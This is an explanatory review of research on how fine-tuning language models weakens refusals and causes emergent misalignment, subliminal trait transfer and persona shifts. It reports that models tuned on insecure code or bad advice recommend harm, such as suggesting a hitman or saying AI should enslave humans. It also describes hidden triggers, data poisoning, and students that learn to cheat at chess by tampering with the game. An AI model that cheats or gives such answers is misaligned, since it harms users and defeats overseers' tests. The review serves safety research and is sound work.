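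In Cho and colleagues' tests, the harmfulness rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in six models trained this way and rose by almost 25 in two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the whole decline comes from two training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already complied with most harmful requests before this training. The other four models became slightly more harmful, by between 1 and 4 points when the five test sets are pooled.

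The fairest comparison is among three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised its rate by 4 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 15 points in one model and 34 in another. Other teams made the two supervised models with their own data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety training can also survive later training for helpfulness. He studied four open models that carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as changing a patient's medication. Most of these requests are legitimate, and the safe response is usually to check the facts or ask the user before acting. The models did badly at first, so Plaut trained them for safety and then for helpfulness. He compared the result with models that had received only the helpfulness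 training:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}_{\text{both}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{\text{safety}_{\text{safety only}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

On average, 84 percent of the gain persisted. The second round of training included a penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model, which may have helped. Plaut doesn't think this contradicts the studies on refusals, because he measured a different kind of safety.

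### Explanations for the loss

One of the two explanations Qi and colleagues offered is forgetting, since training on new answers does nothing to preserve older behavior. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the new content was the cause by having the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then training it on those answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before training.

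The mathematics of fine-tuning gives a reason to expect this. If a model $p_\theta$ samples the answers $a$ itself at temperature 1, the average push on its weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)\right] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The pushes from individual answers cancel out on average, at least at the start of training. With answers from another source they generally don't, and the weights move.

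Fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals without permanently removing its safety behavior. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* compared how models respond to small changes in their weights before and after fine-tuning. For harmful content, the pattern of responses remained similar, which suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it.

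Qi and colleagues' other explanation is that helpfulness conflicts with refusal. A typical instruction dataset has thousands of requests followed by answers and hardly any refusals, so training on it makes a model more likely to comply in general. In a more extreme experiment, they wrote ten conversations with no harmful content that trained a model to be completely obedient. After ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0 to 87.3 percent. Neither OpenAI's content filter nor the GPT-4 judge had flagged any of the conversations. But the conversations were designed to break refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is in ordinary datasets. ORCA doesn't fit the explanation well, since it also consists of instructions and answers but did almost no damage.

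Some harmless examples may push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and others that found examples containing lists or mathematical formatting tend to do the most damage. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* that a small group of outliers in a harmless dataset can do most of the harm. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) also include data similarity in their theory of the conflict between safety and capability, in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

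Similarity has been hard to confirm as a general explanation. Kim and colleagues measured how closely three datasets resembled a collection of safety examples. ORCA scored highest at 0.013, followed by Alpaca at 0.005 and Dolly at 0.002. They considered even ORCA's score too low to explain much. Their measure averages over a whole dataset, so it could miss a few damaging examples.

The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, may also affect how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. Fine-tuning makes an answer more likely given the system prompt in the example, so the new behavior can be partly tied to that prompt. The model with a hidden trigger, which complied with far more harmful requests when certain words appeared, is an extreme case. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their rates may not apply when a developer trains with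 one prompt and deploys with another. That developer should test the model with the prompt customers will use.

### Mixing in safety examples

An obvious remedy is to include some harmful requests with refusals in the training data. For $m$ ordinary examples and $n$ safety examples, with a harmful request $h_j$ and a refusal $q_j$ in each of the latter, training then minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p(q_j \mid s_j, h_j)$$

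The second sum penalizes the model for losing its refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the harmfulness rates fell:

| Main training data | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% with 250; 19.7% with 500; 22.1% with 1,000 |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% with 10; 26.4% with 50; 23.0% with 100 |

For Alpaca, increasing the number of safety examples from 250 to 1,000 made no real difference. The best and worst of the three results differed by only eight requests out of 330. None of the mixtures restored the starting rates of 5.5 and 1.8 percent. Qi and colleagues note that the original model had undergone reinforcement learning for safety, which a few hundred supervised examples may not be able to replace.

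Adding the wrong examples to the fine-tuning data can weaken refusals further. Paramkusham mixed in preferred answers from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the two models that had refused harmful requests before training, the rate of failing to refuse was on average 9.6 percentage points higher than after training on specialist data alone. Results for Gemma-2 2B, the worse affected of the two, also varied widely between runs. After three runs on financial data that differed only in their random seed, it answered 2.0, 15.0 and 69.5 percent of harmful requests.

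Most of the supposed safety examples were just helpful answers. An adapter trained only on them raised Gemma's rate from 1.5 to 24.5 percent. The mixed runs also used smaller batches and, in law and finance, more than four times as many specialist examples, so the added answers may not be the only cause. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found similar differences among safety datasets for models that write out their reasoning. Only STAR-1 consistently improved safety, while others had little effect or made it worse.

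### Averaging and repairing the weights

Developers can also protect refusals without any safety examples. Kim and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and used the average as the finished model. At step $t$, they updated it by

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current weights and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the average starts from the original model and $\eta$ is 0.99, for example, the original weights still make up about 37 percent of it after 100 steps. With this method, about 2.7 percent of Llama-2's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 4.62 percent for the best ordinary settings. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) does use safety data, but to steer each training step away from changes that weaken refusals. It preserved safety better than standard fine-tuning,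 at a higher cost per step.

Other methods repair a model after training. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector $v$, a set of weight changes associated with safe behavior, at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha v$$

In *SafeTune*, applying the repair at a strength of 0.2 raised the medical model's refusal rate from 57.5 to 72.0 percent, which recovered about half the drop caused by fine-tuning, and barely changed its medical score. The repair took 2.9 seconds. A related method, RESTA, raised the refusal rate only to 60.0 percent and lowered the medical score from 50.6 to 46.5. On a second set of harmful requests, the model refused less often after RESTA than before. SafeMerge, which adjusts the weights layer by layer, brought refusals back toward their original level with almost no loss of medical accuracy.

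The strength of a repair needs as much testing as the fine-tuning did. *SafeTune* applied task arithmetic at full strength in a separate run, and the refusal rate dropped to 13.5 percent and the medical score to 20.7.

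## Training on insecure code makes models misbehave broadly

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a fine-tuned model that gives harmful answers to people who ask ordinary questions. When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, by contrast, the harm still begins with a harmful request. The researchers posted their first results in February 2025 and published an extended account in *Nature* in January 2026.

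The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code, and the target answer is code with a security hole and no comment or explanation. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also changes the copy's permissions so that anyone with access to the computer can read, alter or run it. The researchers deleted comments and checked variable names to keep references to security out of the data, according to the *Peer Review File* (the referees' reports and the replies to them). OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data did not flag the dataset as malicious.

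The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on coding tasks it had not seen, which the original model rarely did. Unexpectedly, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired medications that might make them feel woozy, and told a user fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. Asked for its thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions of this kind, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

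The 20 percent rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because they produced interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance, and Domingues and colleagues note that such rates also depend on the judge and its thresholds. Even 6 percent is a large change, since the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before it was trained on insecure code. The insecure-code models also did markedly worse than the comparison models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on Machiavelli, which measures how often a model breaks ethical norms in social situations.

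Stronger models were more susceptible. With the same training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no misalignment and GPT-3.5 very little, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. A developer who first tested this dataset on a small, cheap model would have seen little sign of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment on 12 open models. Only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and these had 235 billion and 671 billion weights.

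### What the controls rule out

To test whether fine-tuning on code was enough to cause the misalignment, the researchers trained other models on the same 6,000 prompts with secure code as the answers. These models did not become misaligned in a similar way, so the subject of programming, the unusual format of the answers and the amount of training cannot explain the effect without the security holes.

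In another comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned, so the words and patterns in the insecure code aren't enough to cause this by themselves either.

Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent a model perceives behind the answers matters more than their content. Giving a user unsafe code without a warning is deceptive, while giving it to a user who asked for it is helpful. One referee thought this gave the model too much credit. The referee suggested that the explicit requests might instead act as a strong, harmless context that keeps the effects of the training from spreading, which would also fit the result.

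The remaining comparison suggests that emergent misalignment and lost refusals are separate effects. The researchers used a previously published attack to train models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment on ordinary questions. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

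A referee remained unconvinced, arguing that a narrow dataset could be expected to switch refusals off everywhere because Arditi and others had already shown that a single direction inside a model controls refusal. The researchers replied that a model has nothing to refuse when asked about boredom. Refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but the insecure-code models did harm without any malicious user. The comparison with the compliant models supports the researchers, although it doesn't rule out a mechanism common to both kinds of damage.

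Because of this difference, a test made of harmful requests can miss emergent misalignment, as it did for Rao and colleagues. Adding refusals to the training data, the obvious remedy for weakened refusals, would mostly teach an insecure-code model to refuse requests it still refuses.

### Numbers with bad associations, and the format of the question

To test whether the effect was specific to code, Betley and colleagues built a dataset of number sequences. They told GPT-4o in a system prompt to be evil and misaligned, then had it continue the sequences. The continuations often contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the system prompt from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences.

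The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more often when the form of the question was closer to that of the training data. The researchers asked eight questions in three ways: unchanged, with an instruction to answer in a comma-separated list of a few words, and with both that instruction and a list of random numbers in front. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o had produced without a system prompt, or with one that told it to be helpful, had misalignment rates at or near zero in all three versions. Training on numbers is therefore not enough to cause the misaligned answers, and neither are the questions by themselves.

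Format had a similar effect on the insecure-code models. When the researchers asked the insecure version of GPT-4o to reply in JSON, a common format for structured data, or as a Python string, its misalignment rate rose significantly. The Python format raised the rate in every insecure model they tried, including models that had looked normal when they answered in plain English. A company that fine-tunes a model to produce structured data but tests its behavior with ordinary chat questions could therefore miss the problem. Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave only when a message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word, so the model appears normal in tests without it.

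### When the misalignment appears during training

If a model learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned only later, a developer could stop training in between. To check whether this happens, the researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the secure and the insecure data. Every 10 gradient steps, they measured how well it had learned its coding task and sampled 1,000 answers to each of the eight questions.

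Sampling can easily miss changes in rare behavior. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 1,000 samples will most likely contain no harmful answer either before or after, but the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 4.6. The researchers therefore also gave the model incomplete answers in which one word determines whether the answer is harmful, such as a suggestion to hire a "therapist" or a "hitman", and recorded the log-probability of the bad word. In another version, the model had to choose between a good answer and a bad one, labeled A and B.

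For about the first 40 steps, these log-probabilities changed rapidly in both groups of models, so the early change came from fine-tuning on code in general. After that, the probability of the misaligned choice kept rising in the insecure models but leveled off or fell in the secure models. The two groups' coding behavior began to diverge before step 40 and kept developing afterwards. Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping early would not solve the problem. After the first pass over the data, further passes did not make the models much worse.

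Schreiber and Goldstein were more hopeful about early stopping. They looked at seven training runs on open models that had ended in misalignment and searched each for the last checkpoint at which the insecure model was no more misaligned than its secure counterpart. By then the models had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task on average, and 75 and 87 percent in the two worst runs. The step numbers can't be compared directly with those of Betley and colleagues, because Schreiber and Goldstein used much bigger steps of 128 examples each, and a whole run took only about 40 steps rather than more than 300. A developer using this method also has to know to test for misalignment, because the score on the task doesn't show when to stop.

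### Models without post-training

Post-training might have contributed to the effect, because a model that has learned to tell good answers from bad ones could be easier to shift toward bad answers in general. To test this, Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

After fine-tuning on either coding dataset, the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers put each question into a request to complete a small web application. They also had to distinguish broad misalignment from the insecure code the model had learned to write. For example, a list of things to do as ruler of the world might contain only pleasant ideas except for one command that deletes all the files on a computer. The researchers raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 to filter out such answers, then checked by hand that most of the remaining misaligned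 answers contained something bad besides the code.

Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code did not, so the effect does not require post-training. The base models had a higher rate than the post-trained ones in this setting, but the exact figures deserve caution because an answer can be both insecure code and a sign of broader misalignment, such as a web page that pops up the message "join my cult". Wang and other OpenAI researchers reported supporting evidence without this complication in 2025. They found that OpenAI models without safety training also became misaligned, and that the effect was stronger in the version of o3-mini without safety training than in the safety-trained one.

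### Bad advice and very small adapters

One of the referees objected that few companies would train a product on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code, and asked whether the effect occurred in areas of more practical interest. By then, other teams had found that it did. Turner, Soligo and others (2025) wrote three datasets of bad answers to ordinary questions about medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. In one example, a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product is told that three tablespoons of vinegar will neutralize bleach. In another, a kayaker is told that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary in white water. Rao and colleagues used a version of the financial dataset with 6,000 questions, and paired each risky answer with a safe one.

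These datasets affected open models more than insecure code did. Turner and others measured misalignment rates of up to 40 percent, with more than 95 percent of the answers coherent. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the financial and sports advice each produced a rate close to 40 percent. Models with as few as 0.5 billion weights were also affected, although the rate increased with size in the Qwen and Llama families.

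Chua, Betley and others (2025) used subtler errors in medical, legal and security advice. The replies in the *Peer Review File* give these misalignment rates:

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |

According to Schreiber and Goldstein's account of the same study, insecure code also brought GPT-4.1 to 48 percent but had no effect on Qwen3-32B. They cite a rate of about 42 percent for Qwen3-32B after medical training, far above the 18 percent in the table, so the open model's figures are less certain than they look. With either figure, a developer who found that one bad dataset had no effect on a model could not have assumed the same of another dataset.

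Bad advice can cause some misalignment even without training. Afonin and others (2025) put examples of bad advice or insecure code in the prompt instead. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the resulting misalignment rates were 2 to 17 percent for medical and security advice and zero for insecure code.

The change to the model can also be tiny by some measures. Turner and others produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trained numbers, or 0.05 percent as many as the matrix itself. However, Rao and colleagues' version of this setup uses a large scaling constant, which amplifies the adapter's contribution.

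The practical risk depends on how much of the training data is bad. Wang and others mixed harmful examples with good ones and found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the coding examples were insecure. For medical advice, 25 percent was enough. A carefully checked company dataset with a few wrong answers would fall well below both thresholds. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues agreed that the effect is unlikely in most realistic fine-tuning of this kind. They were more concerned about deliberate poisoning of training data and about data written by a misaligned model, in which most of the answers could be bad.

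Most of the datasets in these studies were written at least partly by language models. Wang and others also trained models on incorrect answers written by people. This caused broad misalignment too, but the misaligned models were often incoherent as well, so the effect of training on ordinary human mistakes is less clear.

Starting with a better-aligned model does not seem to help much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that were pretrained in different ways. Some, including one whose pretraining text was weighted in favor of alignment, started with substantially lower misalignment rates. After fine-tuning on the medical, financial or sports advice, all four were misaligned and gave similarly extreme answers.

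Misalignment looks easier to repair after the fact. Wang and others found that brief further training on good examples notably reduced it, even when the examples came from a different subject. Rao and colleagues at first saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

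### Data that looks harmless

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) showed that training data can cause emergent misalignment without being obviously dangerous, as the advice in the medical dataset was. Woodruff had noticed that models with emergent misalignment tended to like music, art and buildings that most people dislike, and he tested whether training a model on unpopular preferences would make it misaligned. In his dataset, a user asks an open question about taste and the model names an unpopular preference. Claude Sonnet 4 generated most of the preferences from a few that Woodruff had selected, and none of the prompts mentioned harm or bad behavior.

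After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9 percent of the questions from the original experiments. A control dataset in which the model stated popular preferences, in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment. The effect therefore came mostly from the preferences being unpopular, not from the model voicing opinions. Woodruff also wrote longer, milder versions in which the model explains its taste, and the unpopular preferences still caused misalignment. He found the same effect in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

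The size of the effect is uncertain. The model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences in *Position* had a misalignment rate of only 5.9 percent. A reader of Woodruff's note also asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or just unpopular ones, since many evil opinions are also unpopular. The control with popular preferences doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, a company that searched this training data for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove.

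Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, described an even more innocent-looking dataset in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team added 90 biographical facts, such as a person's favorite soup and composer, to a model's training data. No single fact was political, and a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had little reason to object. But together they matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify itself as Hitler.

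### Traits passed on through meaningless numbers

Cloud and others reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no meaningful connection to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters give one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt that tells it, for example, to love cats. They then have the teacher continue sequences of random three-digit numbers and discard every answer that contains anything else. Next, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student never sees the prompt about cats, yet it names the cat as its favorite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

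The information in these sequences seems to lie in slight statistical preferences for some digits over others, unlike in the dataset with 666 and 911, where the numbers themselves had bad associations. These digit preferences mean nothing to a human reader, and another model may not pick them up either. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls passed between models that came from the same original, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

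A short calculation makes the role of common origin plausible. Suppose that training has given the teacher its trait by changing the original weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\delta$. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to predict the teacher's numbers. For small changes, the gap between the two models' predictions about numbers is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)^{\top} F\, (\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)$$

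where $F$ is a matrix that describes how strongly changes in the weights affect those predictions. With learning rate $\eta$, the student's first gradient step is $\eta F\delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

$$\delta^{\top}(\eta F \delta) = \eta\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta \ge 0$$

because the gap between two sets of predictions can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, even though the data contains only numbers. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. The calculation doesn't say how much of the trait gets through, and it doesn't cover a teacher that has its trait from a system prompt, since that teacher's weights are the same as the student's.

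How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preference varies enormously with the training method and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions about animals. Training with a rank-32 adapter raised the figure to 50.4 percent, but a rank-2 adapter lowered it to 1.0 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. The 50.4 percent was measured with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the same model mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of its answers.

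Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact of low-rank adapters. That fragility is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to plant a trait reliably. It is less reassuring for developers, because fine-tuning with adapters is common and many products keep the same system prompt throughout. Cloud and others also found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service.

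A trait can survive several rounds of this. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 90 examples to prefer owls. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated, trained another fresh copy on numbers from the first copy, and continued for ten generations. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 percent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers had chosen two of their three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain may lose the trait faster. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth student didn't mention owls, but measurements of its internal states still showed a shift toward the teachers that preferred owls.

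Researchers have also passed on traits more harmful than a fondness for owls in the same way, including sycophancy and malicious personas. Dubiński and colleagues tested a tendency to cheat, using a chess program that a language model can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They manipulated a teacher's internal states so that it always tried to cheat, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. These students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of teachers without the tendency.

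The researchers gave the chess students the teacher's numbers and also its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A company that trains on text from another model usually has only the text. In a different experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used only the text from a teacher that was good at counting letters. They trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 everyday instructions, after removing anything related to counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

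## Why narrow training spreads, and how well the effect is measured

Researchers have proposed several explanations for emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues point out that each one is based on a different combination of models, datasets and training code, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

### A bad persona that training strengthens

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched the inside of GPT-4o for whatever fine-tuning had changed. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the model's internal state at each token into a few active features out of a fixed stock, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to something a person can recognize. The researchers ran the tool before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 features whose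 activity had risen most on 44 test questions. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction $d$ to the internal state $h$ at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Strengthening ten of the features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing them made the fine-tuned models behave better. In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in its activity correctly separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

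Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with the first phase of training, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, including bad ones. A reckless speaker is likely to give bad medical advice, so strengthening the model's imitation of that speaker is a quick way to make the target answers more probable. This would also affect the model's answers about money, marriage and the future of AI, because it would imitate the same speaker there. Written reasoning from versions of OpenAI's o3-mini gave some direct support for this explanation. After reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for incorrect answers, their reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona", and did so on substantially more prompts than after training that rewarded correct answers.

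Chen and others at Anthropic looked for such traits more directly in *Persona vectors* (2025). They compared a model's internal states when it displayed a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, with its states when it didn't, and used the difference as the direction for that trait. The open models they tested included a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, according to The Decoder.

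Steering shows that a persona can produce misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning has to act through one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in internal states had to come from the description. These differences gave a set of directions for each of four subject areas, including code, and the sets overlapped by about half, hundreds of times more than random ones would.

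When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's internal states throughout a fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the model without fine-tuning it raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. But removing the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it had nothing to generalize from. The drop to zero is therefore weaker evidence about why the behavior spreads than it first appears.

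### A general solution that is easier to learn

If a persona is behind the effect, models trained on different bad data should change in similar ways, and Soligo and others reported in 2025 that they do. The team extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model's internal states and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most of the values were above 0.8. Soligo and others could also use a single such direction to cause or remove misalignment.

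In a 2026 follow-up, Soligo and others examined why training produces a broadly bad model instead of one that is bad only about, say, medicine. They found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. This is plausible, because nothing in a dataset of only bad medical advice teaches the model the extra rule that would confine the behavior to medicine.

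In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They hoped that one would produce a model that learned the advice equally well while behaving better elsewhere, but none did. The small differences between runs shrank further as they evaluated more answers. In most of their other combinations of model and dataset, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely.

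### The intent that the data imply

Betley and colleagues explained their results by the intent behind the insecure code. Nadaf measured how early in training it matters whether users have asked for such code for educational purposes. For each test question he took one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and computed the margin

$$M = \log p(a_{\text{misaligned}}) - \log p(a_{\text{aligned}})$$

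He then calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would change $M$. In 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, the first step on insecure code raised $M$ more than the first step on the same code with an educational request did.

The difference was consistent but small, about 7 percent of the rise that both kinds of data caused. A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model toward misaligned answers more directly than a step on insecure code. After 375 steps, intent no longer visibly affected the models' answers. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of the usual questions, and those trained on the educational version to between 4.5 and 8.0 percent. Intent clearly mattered in GPT-4o, where Betley and colleagues found a large gap, but it seems to have had little influence on this much smaller model.

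### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues doubt that the effect requires a persona. They treat it as ordinary generalization, in which fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts that it already represents much like the training prompts. To test this, they collected 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, keeping only those that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal state $h_q$ at the last token of each question $q$, as well as the average state $\mu$ over the training prompts. The distance between the question and the training data was

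$$d(q) = 1 - \frac{h_q \cdot \mu}{\lVert h_q \rVert\, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and its answer's score averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data generally received worse answers. The average was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

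The way this correlation was calculated makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which hides much of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four training datasets, all but insecure code, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, and such questions leave more room for a harmful answer.

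The scores are also rough, since the judge's rank correlation with a human scorer was only 0.60 on 200 answers. Random scoring errors normally weaken a correlation rather than create one. But if the judge was harsher on certain kinds of questions, and those questions happened to lie near the training data, it could have created a correlation between the scores and closeness to that data.

Li and colleagues next changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For example, they turned a question about exercise and blood donation, and its wrong answer, into a programming task with the same error in the code. Training on code caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than training on the same content written as advice or chat. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, so this result fits the idea that training data causes more misalignment when it is more similar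 to the test questions.

The supposedly shared direction also depended on format. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The researchers then tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. The high similarities that Soligo and others found may therefore reflect how alike their datasets were.

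To compare emergent misalignment with a persona, Li and colleagues instructed four original models to be evil and measured the same correlation on 2,000 unfiltered questions. It averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. They concluded that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil persona. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this measure did not distinguish the two.

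The experiment rules out a persona that fine-tuning turns on equally for every prompt. Fine-tuning could still turn on a persona more strongly for prompts close to the training data, which would fit both Wang and colleagues' steering results and Li and colleagues' correlations. The persona would then be what changes in the model, and closeness to the training data would determine which prompts show the change.

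The simplest alternative explanation is that fine-tuning damages a model in general, and some of the damage looks like malice. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions that people had posted online. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused broad misalignment. In *Position*, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time after training on 200 harmless, correct answers that mentioned things like manure or stool samples. Another team had measured 4.0 percent after training a model on deliberately bad code. When rates are this low, researchers need to compare the results with those from harmless but unusual data before they can attribute the misalignment to harmful content.

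### How the test changes the rate

A misalignment rate depends on the exact wording of the questions. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged, and sampled 30 answers to each variant. In four fine-tuned models, the spread in the variants' average scores was 52 to 74 points on the 100-point scale.

The number of answers also limits what a test can detect. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) sampled one answer to each of 72 questions, so a single misaligned answer made up 1.4 percent of the total. The study treated a model as dangerous only if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned, which takes at least five.

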